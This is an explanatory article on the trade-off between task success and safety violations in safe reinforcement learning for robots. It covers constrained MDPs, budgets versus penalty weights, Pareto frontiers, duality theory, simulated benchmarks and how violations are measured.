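# The trade-off curve between task success and safety violations in robot learning studies

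## Robot tasks with a safety budget, and the curve they trace

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which engineers train a robot by trial and error to do a task while limiting some measured harm, such as collisions or time spent in a forbidden area. Training produces a policy, a program (these days a neural network) that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Task performance and safety usually conflict, because a robot that stays far from every obstacle arrives late or never, while one that heads straight for its target hits things on the way. Engineers can choose how cautious a policy becomes. If they train at several settings and plot task performance against safety violations, the best results fall along a curve, whose shape shows how much performance they would lose on that task by making the robot slightly safer.

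### A wheeled robot among hazard zones

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of simulated robot tasks, includes one in which a small car with two driven wheels must reach a goal on a flat floor with hazard zones. When the car enters the goal circle, it earns a reward and a new goal appears at a random place, while the rest of the layout stays the same. The car also earns a small reward for getting closer to the goal, which gives training a signal before the car first reaches one. The return is the sum of these rewards over one episode, which runs from a fresh start to the time limit. Return is the natural score for this task because new goals keep appearing. For tasks with a definite end, such as picking up a bowl and putting it somewhere, researchers more often report the success rate, the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task.

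The car can drive through hazards, but the simulator records a cost for doing so, separate from the reward. It might, for example, add one unit for each time step the car spends inside a hazard zone. In 2023 Ji and colleagues trained the car with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common training algorithm that does not use the cost), and it collected an average return of about 33 per episode at an average cost of about 59. This result is at the high-return, high-cost end of the curve. A car that never moved would be at the other end, with no return and, if it started outside the zones, no cost.

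The standard way to write down the problem is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process describes an agent that moves from state to state: at each time step it takes an action, the odds of what happens next depend only on the present state and that action, and a reward follows. The constrained version adds the cost and a ceiling on it. Write J_R(π) for the return that policy π collects on average, J_C(π) for the cost it runs up on average, and d for the ceiling. The problem is then to

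maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The ceiling applies to average cost, so a policy that incurs no cost in nineteen episodes and 400 units in the twentieth meets a ceiling of 25, because its average is 20. Other measures of violation would catch such a policy. The average also has several definitions. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the field's main formalism, allows plain sums over an episode, per-step averages, or discounted sums, which count later time steps for less than earlier ones. Ji and colleagues use discounted sums in their definitions and episode totals in their results.

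### Budget, achieved cost and penalty weight

The ceiling d is the budget (many papers say "cost limit"), and a person picks it before training starts. The achieved cost is the cost measured when the finished policy runs. The penalty weight, λ, is how much return the training procedure subtracts for each unit of cost. The three are easy to confuse because they all tend to change when the robot becomes more careful.

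OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced an earlier suite of the same kind, illustrates the difference between a penalty weight and a budget with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer can fix the fine, which is the penalty weight, and see how many collisions result. If trips pay well enough, though, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. Alternatively, the designer can fix an acceptable collision rate, which is the budget, and keep changing the fine until the car meets it.

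Ray and colleagues argued in 2019 that designers cannot determine the right penalty for safety violations from a safety specification before training. If the penalty is too low, the policy is unsafe, and if it is too high, the policy may not learn anything. A safety budget is at least expressed in units that a safety engineer can debate.

Many training methods connect the two through the Lagrangian, a device from constrained optimisation that folds the ceiling into the objective:

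L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d).

The bracketed term is the amount by which the policy exceeds the safety budget d. When the policy goes over budget, the method subtracts λ times the excess from its score, and when the policy stays under, the method adds λ times the shortfall. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the budget doesn't affect which policy scores best. Training with a fixed penalty weight therefore does not enforce a budget, even if a study reports a limit next to the result, though the researchers may have used that limit to choose λ. The budget affects training only if λ changes during training.

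Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the basic rule for moving it, which amounts to

λ_new = max(0, λ_old + η (J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a small step size. A λ that follows such a rule is an adaptive multiplier. Suppose λ stands at 1, η is 0.035, the budget is 25, and the car is running up 45 per episode. The overspend is 20, so λ rises by 0.7 to 1.7, hazards become dearer, and the next round of training pushes the car to steer wider. Once its cost drops below 25, the same rule brings λ down again. The floor at zero ensures that the method never pays the robot for causing harm. Ideally λ settles where the best policy just meets the budget, or at zero if the budget does not bind. In practice it tends to swing past and back. A common variant called PID control, an old technique from industrial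 engineering, adds terms for the current overspend and for how fast the cost is rising, to damp the swings.

Training with a safety budget doesn't guarantee that a policy will stay within it, as Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) note of the Lagrangian method in their benchmark, *GUARD*. The gap between the budget and the achieved cost can be large. On the car task, Ji and colleagues (2023) gave eight constrained algorithms the same budget of 25. The trained policies' costs ranged from about 10 to about 62 per episode, and four of the eight exceeded the budget. Spoor and colleagues chose a fixed λ to suit a budget of 25 on a task of driving in circles, but the average cost was only 4.75.

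A curve meant to show what the robot can do has to plot return against achieved cost rather than the budget. Spoor and colleagues also trained the suite's simplest robot, Point, on the goal-and-hazards task with PID control, at budgets of 10 and 25. The average returns were 22.34 and 24.73, and the average costs were 27.47 and 30.84, so the robot exceeded its budget at both settings. For these same policies, return rises by about 0.16 per unit of budget but by about 0.71 per unit of achieved cost, more than four times as much. The differences are not much larger than the scatter between training runs, so neither slope is a very reliable measurement.

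Penalty weights are also hard to compare between studies. λ is an amount of return per unit of cost, so doubling every reward doubles the λ that produces the same behaviour. Spoor and colleagues rescale their training so that return and cost have equal influence at λ = 1 in every task. Without such a correction, the same λ may produce different degrees of caution in different papers.

### Dominance and the frontier

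Each trained policy has an operating point, a pair of numbers that measure how well it does the task and how much it violates the rule. Suppose an engineer gives the wheeled robot a version of the task with a single goal, so that success rate is meaningful, and trains it six times at different settings. The results here are invented.

| Policy | Success rate | Average cost per episode | On the frontier? |
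|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38% | 2 | yes |
| B | 62% | 8 | yes |
| C | 58% | 14 | no, B dominates it |
| D | 79% | 20 | yes |
| E | 76% | 31 | no, D dominates it |
| F | 84% | 45 | yes |

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. B succeeds more often than C and commits fewer safety violations, so on these two measures there is no reason to run C. D likewise dominates E. The four policies that no other policy dominates make up the frontier, often called the "Pareto frontier". An engineer using any of these four can improve one measure only by worsening the other.

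With a budget of 10, the engineer would run B. With a budget of 25, the engineer would run D and leave 5 units unused, because none of the four policies uses exactly 25. The frontier also depends on which policies have been trained. If the engineer had never trained B, C would be on it. A frontier from a handful of runs may therefore lie well below what the robot could do, so researchers run sweeps, training at a series of budgets or penalty weights. Spoor and colleagues used 25 values of λ between 0.1 and 10 for each task.

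The rate of exchange changes along the way. Going from A to B, six more units of cost buy 24 percentage points of success, or 4 points per unit. Between B and D the rate falls to about 1.4, and between D and F it is only 0.2. (Theory predicts this kind of flattening, at least if the engineer may switch at random between policies from one episode to the next.)

Now suppose a new algorithm produces a policy with 79% success at a cost of 8. The engineer could already cut the cost from 20 to 8 by switching from D to B, but would lose 17 points of success. The new policy makes the same cut and keeps D's success rate. If the new algorithm does this at other settings too, the whole frontier has shifted. In a paper that compares only two policies, such a shift can look the same as a move along the old frontier.

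### The simulated test suites

Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, has three robots (Point, the two-wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo) that reach goals, press buttons or push boxes through clutter. Each of its 18 benchmark environments has a new random layout in each episode, so a policy cannot succeed by memorising one route.

Safety-Gymnasium, by Ji and colleagues, moves these tasks to newer simulation software and adds robots and hazards. It also includes locomotion tasks, in which simulated robots such as a one-legged hopper or a humanoid earn reward for moving fast and incur one unit of cost for each time step above a speed limit.

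In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made SafeLIBERO by adding everyday objects as obstacles to 16 existing manipulation tasks for robot arms. The obstacles are either close to the target object or across the arm's path, and there are 1,600 episodes in all. The researchers record success and collisions separately and let an episode continue after a collision, so an arm can hit a milk carton and still score a success. A stricter measure, the safe success rate, counts only successful episodes with no violations.

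Zhang and colleagues introduced Safety-CHORES in 2025 with their SafeVLA method. In computer-generated homes, a Stretch robot, which is a mobile base with an extending arm, follows written instructions to find or fetch things. *ShieldVLA* (2026) lists the hazards as corners, blind spots, fragile collections, critical points and dangerous equipment.

On the last two suites, the policy is usually a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs actions. Such models are expensive to retrain, and Hu and colleagues leave theirs unchanged, adding a filter that changes an action only when the arm would otherwise get too close to an obstacle too fast. This method has no penalty weight, but how quickly the filter lets the arm close the remaining distance can still be adjusted.

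All four suites are simulators, so a frontier from any of them describes a simulated robot. Ji and colleagues warned in 2023 that their results might not carry over well to complex real-world applications, and Zhao and colleagues criticised Safety Gym that year for its crude model of physical contact.

### What to ask of a frontier

The curve's slope where the robot would operate is the extra return or success per extra unit of safety cost. A steep slope means that the safety requirement is restrictive at that point, so tightening the budget gives up a lot of return or success. As Spoor and colleagues point out, it does not mean that the task is hard to learn.

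The curve may have a knee, a point where it changes from steep to flat. In the invented table, D is a candidate, since the next 25 units of cost add only 5 points of success. A clear knee would make the budget much easier to choose, because an engineer could set it at that point.

If changing the algorithm shifts the frontier substantially, it may make more sense to replace an old method than to keep adjusting its level of caution.

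Reporting one point instead of a whole curve can be enough if the safety budget is the most harm that people will accept. If that limit is 25 units per episode, it hardly matters what the robot could do at 100. Ray and colleagues thought that safety requirements generally have a saturation point of this kind. But Spoor and colleagues observe that people often set the limit arbitrarily. In that case, a reader who sees only one point cannot tell whether a slightly different budget would have changed the result a great deal or hardly at all.

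## The shape that theory predicts

Imagine a training method that always finds the best possible policy for any budget. A short argument fixes the general shape of the curve it would trace, whatever the robot or the task. Write R*(d) for the highest average return of any policy whose average cost is at most d:

R*(d) = max J_R(π) over all policies π with J_C(π) ≤ d.

### Why the ideal curve rises and flattens

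R*(d) cannot fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget can only add policies to choose from. For example, a policy with an average cost of 8 meets a budget of 10 and also a budget of 15.

The curve is also concave, which means that a straight line between two of its points never passes above it. Let π₁ be the best policy for budget d₁ and π₂ the best for d₂. At the start of each episode the engineer picks π₁ with probability μ and π₂ otherwise, and the robot follows the chosen policy to the end. Its trajectories then follow the two policies' distributions in those proportions, and the average return is the weighted average of the two returns, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows in a textbook proof. The same goes for cost. The mixture costs at most μd₁ + (1 − μ)d₂ and returns μR*(d₁) + (1 − μ)R*(d₂). The best policy for the in-between budget does at least as well:

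R*(μd₁ + (1 − μ)d₂) ≥ μR*(d₁) + (1 − μ)R*(d₂).

So each extra unit of budget buys at most as much return as the one before it. The ideal curve can turn from steep to flat but never from flat to steep. (The curve that Spoor and colleagues measured for a one-legged hopper is steep, then flatter, then steep again, so it cannot be the ideal one.)

A single policy can reach these averages by randomising its actions during each episode, without a coin toss beforehand. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, showed this for problems with finitely many states using occupation measures, which record how much of its time a policy spends in each state taking each action. Return and cost are both weighted sums over that record, so the constrained problem becomes a linear program, with the budget as the limit in one constraint. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained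 Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved the same concavity for continuous states and actions, such as a robot's positions and motor commands. They assumed discounted sums, bounded rewards, and sets of states and actions that are compact (roughly, closed and limited in extent).

In finite problems, the curve is made of straight segments. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) describes its geometry for systems that run indefinitely and are scored on long-run averages. Each corner is a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Policies at neighbouring corners differ in a single state, and policies on the edge between them randomise only in that state. Suppose an engineer wants an equal blend of two neighbouring policies, and the first spends 30% of its time in the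 state where they differ while the second spends 10%. By Luo and Pappas's formula, the blended policy must take the first policy's action there with probability 0.75, rather than 0.5.

R*(d) stays flat once the budget reaches the cost of the policy with the highest overall return (the lowest-cost such policy, if several tie), because the constraint no longer matters. For any budget below the lowest achievable cost, no policy qualifies and R*(d) is undefined. For example, a car that starts inside a hazard zone incurs some cost before it can get out. Only the part of the curve between these two budgets belongs to the frontier. The curve rises throughout this part because its slope never increases, so it cannot level off and then rise again.

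### The penalty weight is a slope

Training with a fixed penalty weight λ tries to maximise the score J_R − λJ_C. On a plot with cost J_C on the horizontal axis and return J_R on the vertical axis, all operating points with the same score s lie on the line J_R = s + λJ_C, which has slope λ. A higher score moves the line up, so the best policy lies on the highest line of slope λ that still touches the set of achievable points, called a supporting line.

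The penalty weight λ is therefore the local rate at which return trades against cost. At the chosen policy, allowing one more unit of cost would raise return by at most λ, and cutting one unit would lower it by at least λ. The line is horizontal and touches the top of the curve when λ = 0, and it is nearly vertical and touches the left end when λ is very large.

This reading works only if training subtracts λ units of return per unit of cost. Spoor and colleagues multiply the cost part of each training update by a further factor, β, which changes during training. Their effective exchange rate is λβ, so λ alone does not give the slopes of their curves.

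### A policy that no penalty weight selects

Take three invented policies, unrelated to the six in the earlier table. The robot earns a reward of 1 for completing the task and nothing else, so its return is its success rate. Policy A has cost 0 and success 0.20, B has cost 10 and success 0.35, and C has cost 20 and success 0.80. None of them dominates another. Their penalised scores, success minus λ times cost, are:

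| Penalty weight λ | A | B | C | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.60 | C |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.40 | C |
| 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | A and C tie |
| 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.00 | A |

B is never the best choice, because it beats A only when λ is below 0.015 and beats C only when λ is above 0.045. The best choice switches between A and C at λ = 0.03, which is the slope of the straight line joining them (0.60 more success for 20 more units of cost). However many penalty weights an engineer tries, they will therefore get only two operating points, except at an exact tie.

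B lies below that line. If the engineer tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between A and C, the average cost is 10 and the success rate is 0.50, compared with 0.35 for B at the same cost. So whether B is on the frontier depends on whether the engineer accepts mixtures. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) draws the same distinction more generally, noting that weighted sums of objectives recover the convex hull, the outer boundary formed by joining the best points with straight lines, and that an undominated deterministic policy can lie inside it. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) notes that when policies can be randomised, the hull is enough to construct every Pareto-optimal policy.

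The example also shows what "zero duality gap" means in the title of Paternain and colleagues' paper. With the budget fixed at 10, each policy gets the score success − λ(cost − 10). A policy that meets the budget scores at least its own success rate, so the top score at any λ is an upper limit on the success rate possible within the budget. This limit is 0.60 at both λ = 0.02 (from C) and λ = 0.04 (from A). The lowest limit is 0.50, at λ = 0.03, and the fair coin between A and C achieves it. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest limit and the success rate of the best policy within the budget, so here it is zero. If the engineer had to choose one of the three policies instead of mixing them, the best would be B at 0.35 and the gap would be 0.15.

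Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero under the assumptions above plus Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to stay strictly inside the budget. Their proof doesn't cover the left end of the curve, where the slope may be infinite, in which case no finite λ would keep the policy at that point. In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, Altman also found no gap, under suitable conditions, for undiscounted totals, which are closer to what robot studies usually plot.

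### What a budget sweep adds

Paternain and colleagues concluded from the zero gap that penalty weights and budgets trace the same frontier. This is true of the line between A and C, but it is less useful to someone running a sweep. At λ = 0.03, A, C and every mixture of the two score 0.20, so nothing in training favours the fair coin, and training may never produce a mixture at all. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on this problem, points out that when there is only one reward to maximise, some deterministic policy is always among the best. A solver can therefore always return a corner of the curve, even when the solution to the constrained problem lies on an edge.

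*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three places. An agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two monitoring posts and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it can move to either post, and from a post it can stay or return. Under the best policy, the agent chooses between its two options with equal probability at every step, which puts it in each place a third of the time. If the two requirements are replaced with fixed bonuses for time at the posts, no choice of bonuses singles out this policy. When time at the base is worth 1 and both bonuses are below 1, the agent returns to the base at every chance and spends half its time there. If one bonus is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays at that post forever. If both equal 1, every policy scores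 the same.

A budget sets a direct limit on safety violations. With budgets of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, an ideal solver that may mix A and C would return success rates of 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, evenly spaced along the line between A and C. If the engineer doesn't allow mixtures, the solver still finds B at a budget of 10. In both cases, a budget sweep finds points that a penalty sweep can miss.

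In practice, however, training with a budget usually uses an adaptive multiplier, which brings back some of the difficulty. If λ starts at 0.025, with a budget of 10 and a step size of 0.001, the best policy is C, which exceeds the budget by 10, so λ rises to 0.035. The best policy is then A, which is 10 under budget, so λ falls back to 0.025. The run keeps alternating between C and A. Averaged over the run, cost is 10 and success is 0.50, as the theory predicts, but the policy saved at the end is either A or C, depending on when training stopped.

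Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved a general version of this. With an adaptive multiplier, behaviour over the whole run meets the constraints and comes close to the best possible return, but no single policy along the way is guaranteed to be close to the best one. When they simulated the monitoring task, the policy switched from never staying at a post to always staying there as the multiplier passed 1. In a variant that improved the policy by small steps, as most robot training does, the policy switched about 8,000 practice runs after the multiplier passed 1. They proposed giving the policy the multiplier as an extra input and continuing to update the multiplier while the robot works.

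Whether a mixture is acceptable depends on the harm. The fair coin meets a budget of 10 on average, but half of the episodes come from a policy that averages 20. The 2020 blog post adds that randomised behaviour is hard to defend in applications such as autonomous driving, where people want decisions they can explain and reproduce. Alternating between the policies on a fixed schedule would remove the randomness. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* shows that a round-robin schedule of this kind is optimal for finite problems with one constraint on a long-run average. But the robot would still spend part of its time running the more dangerous policy.

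### Why trained policies depart from the ideal shape

A measured curve usually connects separately trained policies. If these are effectively deterministic and the engineer doesn't mix them, a point like B is possible, and the curve through A, B and C turns from flat to steep. Averaging across training runs can hide the same jump. If half of the runs at one penalty weight end near A and half near C, their average lands at cost 10 and success 0.50, although no trained policy operates there.

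Neural networks also limit which random policies are available. Paternain and colleagues showed that a network loses little if it can closely imitate any policy, including any pattern of randomisation. Their bound on the loss is proportional to the imitation error divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the loss is at most about one time step's maximum reward plus λ times one step's maximum cost. But they conceded that the usual networks can't imitate every policy, because they output only the mean of an action and sometimes its variance. For example, a robot with a pillar straight ahead might do equally well by swerving left or right, but a single bell curve of steering angles wide enough to cover both is centred on the pillar, which makes steering straight at it the most likely action.

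Local optima are probably a bigger problem in practice. The convergence result of Paternain and colleagues assumes that training always gets within some margin δ of the best penalised score, and δ appears directly in their guarantee. They tested this on a grid world where an agent can cross a river by a short, unsafe bridge or a long, safe one. The agent must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they solved each penalised problem exactly with a shortest-path algorithm, the duality gap effectively vanished. When they instead made one small policy update per round, the gap shrank more slowly, and in theory it settles only near zero. When they grouped neighbouring squares so coarsely that the policy could barely tell places apart, the agent failed to learn the task.

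Every trained policy therefore gives only a lower bound on R*(d), and the shortfall can differ between settings. If a tight budget slows learning and all runs stop after the same number of steps, policies trained under tight budgets will fall further short of their optimum than those trained under loose ones. The measured curve will then look steeper than the true curve where budgets are tight.

The vertical axis may also show something that training did not maximise. The car in Safety-Gymnasium earns reward for getting closer to its goal, and a robot arm might earn reward for moving its hand towards a bowl. A policy can collect more of this reward and still complete the task less often. The best achievable success rate is a concave function of the budget, because success rate is an average of ones and zeros and mixing policies affects it in the same way as return. But these policies were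 trained to maximise return, so a plot of their success rates can take almost any shape.

The concavity argument fails if the horizontal axis shows the worst episode, because tossing a coin between A and C does not average their worst episodes. The mixture's worst episode is as bad as C's. The argument can also fail when the physics is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example where the probabilities of moving between states lie within a range and the policy has to be good enough for the worst of them. The duality gap in this example is above zero, and it closes when the range shrinks to a single value.

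### When the curve bends backward

A sweep over penalty weights sometimes produces a policy with lower cost and higher success than its neighbour. For example, a policy D, trained with no penalty, might have cost 30 and success 0.65. If A, C and D are joined in order of decreasing penalty weight, the plotted path rises from A to C and then falls to D.

The ideal curve can't fall as the budget rises. C meets a budget of 30 as well as a budget of 20, so R*(30) is at least 0.80, and D is at least 0.15 below it. C dominates D, so D is not on the frontier. Moving from D to C replaces a poor policy with a better one, so it doesn't show what the robot would have to give up for safety if it were already on the frontier.

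A policy like D can arise in several ways. Training may have got stuck or stopped too soon. Collisions may spoil the task, for example when the arm knocks over the bowl it should pick up, so that penalising contact also leads to policies that succeed more often. Or D may be the best policy for the reward it was trained on, and look bad only because the plot shows success rather than that reward. A slight bend may also be an artefact of the plotting. Spoor and colleagues found small stretches of this kind on a box-pushing task and on the hopper, and thought that smoothing across very noisy training runs might have caused them.

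A paper that compares only C and D could truthfully report that safety training cut the safety cost by a third and also lowered the failure rate from 35% to 20%. To find how much task success is lost by making the robot safer, an engineer has to drop D first and measure the slope between the remaining points. Between A and C, the slope is three percentage points of success per unit of safety cost.

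## How a frontier is measured

The slope between two policies depends on what the axes show. The vertical axis can show return or success rate, and the horizontal axis can show average cost, the share of episodes with a violation, or total violations during training. Changing the measure on either axis can turn a straight line into a curve even though the robots behave the same.

### Units of return and cost

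Success rate is easy to interpret, but a robot that stops just short of the goal scores the same as one that never moved. Return captures the difference, but its units mean little outside the task. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) rescales return so that the lowest episode return in its data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 100. It also divides each policy's cost by its budget. This shows whether a policy stayed within budget, but a frontier needs the undivided cost, because a policy with a cost of 10 under a budget of 10 and one with a cost of 40 under a budget of 40 both score 1.

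Studies also define cost differently. *Dual Variable Actor-Critic for Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, 2023) uses Safety Gym tasks with a cost that changes smoothly around a hazard and equals half a unit per time step at its edge. A robot can accumulate cost by passing close to a hazard without entering it, so a cost of 10 in this paper doesn't describe the same behavior as a cost of 10 in a study that counts only time steps inside a hazard.

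### Average cost and the chance of any violation

The results below are invented for four policies whose collisions happen independently and at a steady rate. The number of collisions per episode therefore follows a Poisson distribution, and a policy that averages m collisions per episode has at least one with probability 1 − e^(−m). The last column is calculated on the assumption that collisions are equally common in successful and failed episodes.

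| Policy | Success rate | Average collisions | Episodes with a collision | Safe success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 50% | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| X | 60% | 1 | 63% | 22% |
| Y | 70% | 2 | 86% | 9% |
| Z | 80% | 3 | 95% | 4% |

The four policies lie on a straight line when success is plotted against average collisions, with success rising by 10 percentage points for each extra collision. The curve steepens when the horizontal axis is instead the share of episodes with a collision, or violation rate. Success then rises by 0.16 percentage points for each percentage point of violation rate from W to X, by 0.43 from X to Y, and by 1.17 from Y to Z. Tightening the safety limit therefore reduces success at a constant rate on the first plot, but on the second it appears to reduce success faster for the riskiest policies than for the careful ones.

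The ideal curve can't bend this way, because the violation rate is also an average over episodes, so the coin-toss argument applies to it too. If an engineer runs Z in two episodes out of three and W in the third, the robot succeeds 70% of the time and collides twice per episode on average, as with Y. But only 63% of the episodes contain a collision, compared with 86% for Y. So Y is on the frontier if the horizontal axis shows average collisions, but not if it shows the violation rate. Which axis is better depends on whether a second collision in the same episode does further harm.

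Violations often come in clumps, as when a robot arm leans on a shelf for 40 time steps, so a policy can have a high average cost but a low violation rate.

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, avoided the discrepancy by ending each episode at the first violation and assigning it a cost of one, so that average cost equals the probability of a violation. The agents had to follow written rules, such as a limit on how often they could touch lava. Ending the episode early also affects the vertical axis, because an agent that breaks a rule can't collect any more reward. On the grid task, plain PPO collected an average reward of 2.55 and broke its rule in 88% of episodes, while one of the safety-trained policies collected 2.70 and broke it in 28%. The difference in reward is within the scatter between runs, but there is no sign that the safer policy collected less.

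### How serious a violation is

A violation rate also does not measure severity. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores vision-language-action models on existing simulated manipulation tasks against limits on quantities such as contact force, tilt and movement of nearby objects. With a limit of 200 newtons, contacts of 201 and 500 newtons both make an episode unsafe. To separate them, the benchmark divides the excess over the limit by a fixed scale, which for contact force is also 200 newtons, and caps the result at 1, so the two contacts score 0.005 and 1. Each episode gets the score of its worst violation, and the policy's severity index is the average over all episodes, including safe ones.

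The same policies can rank differently on different measures. Among nine policies tested on simulated kitchen tasks, a model called π0 had the lowest share of episodes that were successful but unsafe (12.3%) but the worst severity index. It succeeded in only 32.4% of episodes, so it had few successes that could be unsafe.

The choice of limits also affects the rankings. Fan and colleagues rescored the same episodes with different limits and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Moderate changes left the rankings fairly similar, with an average tau of 0.84, but halving the force limits lowered the tau for the safety rate to 0.55.

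### Safe success

On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, Fan and colleagues found that the model GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 94.2% of episodes and the older OpenVLA-7B in 69.4%. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded unsafely in 24.0% of all episodes and OpenVLA-7B in 10.8%, which leaves safe success rates of 70.2% and 58.6%. Counting only safe successes narrows the gap between the models from about 25 percentage points to 12.

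The safe success rate works well as a single score for choosing a policy, but it causes problems as the vertical axis of a frontier because it already accounts for the violations on the other axis. In the invented table, W has the highest safe success rate and the fewest collisions, so it dominates the other three policies and the frontier shrinks to a single point. A policy's safe success rate also cannot exceed its share of violation-free episodes, so the metric's definition makes the curve bend back somewhat at the risky end.

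The drop is usually smaller than in the table, since violations are less common in successful episodes. Fan and colleagues found violations in 22% of successful episodes and 58% of failed ones. But on one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every policy broke a limit in every successful episode, so safe success was zero for all of them. The cause may be the task or the limit, and an engineer can't tell which from a frontier drawn from these scores.

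Some studies include safety in their definition of success. *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) counts an episode as successful only if the robot ends it in the goal region without having broken a constraint. Comparing this success rate with one from another study that ignores violations would make SAVED look worse than it is.

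### Violations during training

SAVED also shows how much a success rate depends on when it is measured. The method starts from demonstrations, learns a model of how the robot moves, and uses the model to plan ahead. Thananjeyan and colleagues used it to teach a surgical robot to tie knots and recorded a success rate of over 75% during the first 50 training iterations. After training, the robot tied the knot in 20 of 20 trials.

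If the robot learns on real hardware, violations during training do real damage and should count on the violation axis. If it learns in a simulator, the only loss is computing time, and most engineers would care about the finished policy. A robot can also learn entirely from recordings, as in the work of Liu and colleagues, so that training causes no new violations. The recordings still have to be made, and theirs came from training runs of a constrained algorithm in simulation.

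### Sweeps that train one policy per point

The simplest way to trace a curve is to train a separate policy at each of several fixed penalty weights, so each point requires a full training run. Spoor and colleagues did this with 25 weights.

Training at several budgets takes just as long but lets the engineer aim at a particular stretch of the curve. The aim can be rough, and Spoor and colleagues' runs at budgets of 10 and 25 both overshot. Liu and colleagues made their recordings by gradually raising the budget while a constrained algorithm was training, which gave them episodes across a wide range of costs. This takes less training than starting afresh at each budget, but a policy saved along the way may not have settled at its current budget, so it would be a doubtful point on a frontier.

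### One policy that accepts any budget

The Constrained Decision Transformer, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only one training run for the whole curve. It predicts the robot's next action with a transformer, the type of neural network that language models use to predict the next word. Its input is the recent states and actions plus two requested values: the return it should still collect and the cost it may still incur. After each time step, the procedure subtracts that step's reward and cost from the corresponding values.

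The requested return and cost can conflict, because a user may ask for more return than any recorded episode achieved at that cost. Liu and colleagues therefore added copies of the best recorded episodes within the cost limit, relabelled with the impossible request. This teaches the network to accept a lower return rather than exceed the cost limit.

The method was tested on simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots that run between two boundaries or drive in circles. At a requested safety cost of 10, the achieved cost was between 4.5 and 8.8 across the five tasks. Without the relabelled episodes, it was between 13.5 and 18.9. In a further test, the requested return was held fixed while the requested cost varied, with 20 episodes for each of three training seeds at every setting. The achieved cost rose with the requested cost and stayed below it.

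When the requested cost exceeded the highest cost in the recordings, achieved cost and return levelled off. This is reassuring for safety, and much better than the result from a simpler network that copied recorded actions given the state and a budget. Beyond the data, that network's cost rose sharply on one task and its return dropped on the others. The levelling off is easy to misread, though, because it looks like the flat part of the ideal curve, where the constraint no longer matters, but may only reflect the limit of the recorded data.

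Later methods also use a remaining allowance. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, from 2025, feeds the allowance to a policy that also adapts to unfamiliar tasks without retraining. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, rule out any action whose lowest possible future cost exceeds the allowance, and choose the most rewarding of the rest. If each action always has the same result, subtracting each cost from the allowance as it occurs is enough. Brahmanage and Kumar show that this fails when results are random, and they track a different quantity in that case.

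### One policy that accepts any penalty weight

Lee and colleagues gave their policy the penalty weight λ as an input instead of a budget. They drew a new λ at random for each training episode so that the network would learn to act with different levels of caution. After training, an engineer can trace the trade-off curve by varying λ, without retraining. On the task where the Point robot drives to goals among hazards, the curve ran from a policy with an average cost of 10.1 to one with an average reward of 28.0.

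The engineer still has to find the λ that meets a given budget. Lee and colleagues prove that the cost of the best policy never rises as λ rises, so the engineer can use a binary search, trying a middle value, checking whether the estimated cost is above or below the budget, and halving the range each time. The search can find only policies that are optimal for some λ. On all four of their simulated tasks, the policy it found stayed within the budget and used more than 63% of it.

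Three of the four frontiers were as safe as those of standard constrained algorithms. The fourth, from a task in which the Point robot presses buttons while avoiding moving obstacles, was worse on both safety and return. Lee and colleagues say that their policy failed to learn the full range of behaviour on this task because a low safety cost is so hard to achieve. A curve from a single shared network can therefore be worse in places than one from separate policies.

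A shared policy may also perform better than an ordinary one. With λ fixed at 0.6, Lee and colleagues report a score of 4.6 on the penalised objective for the shared policy and 2.6 for an ordinary policy trained for the same number of steps. The size of that advantage is uncertain, because applying their formula to the ordinary policy's reported reward (9.0) and cost (17.2) gives about −0.8 rather than 2.6.

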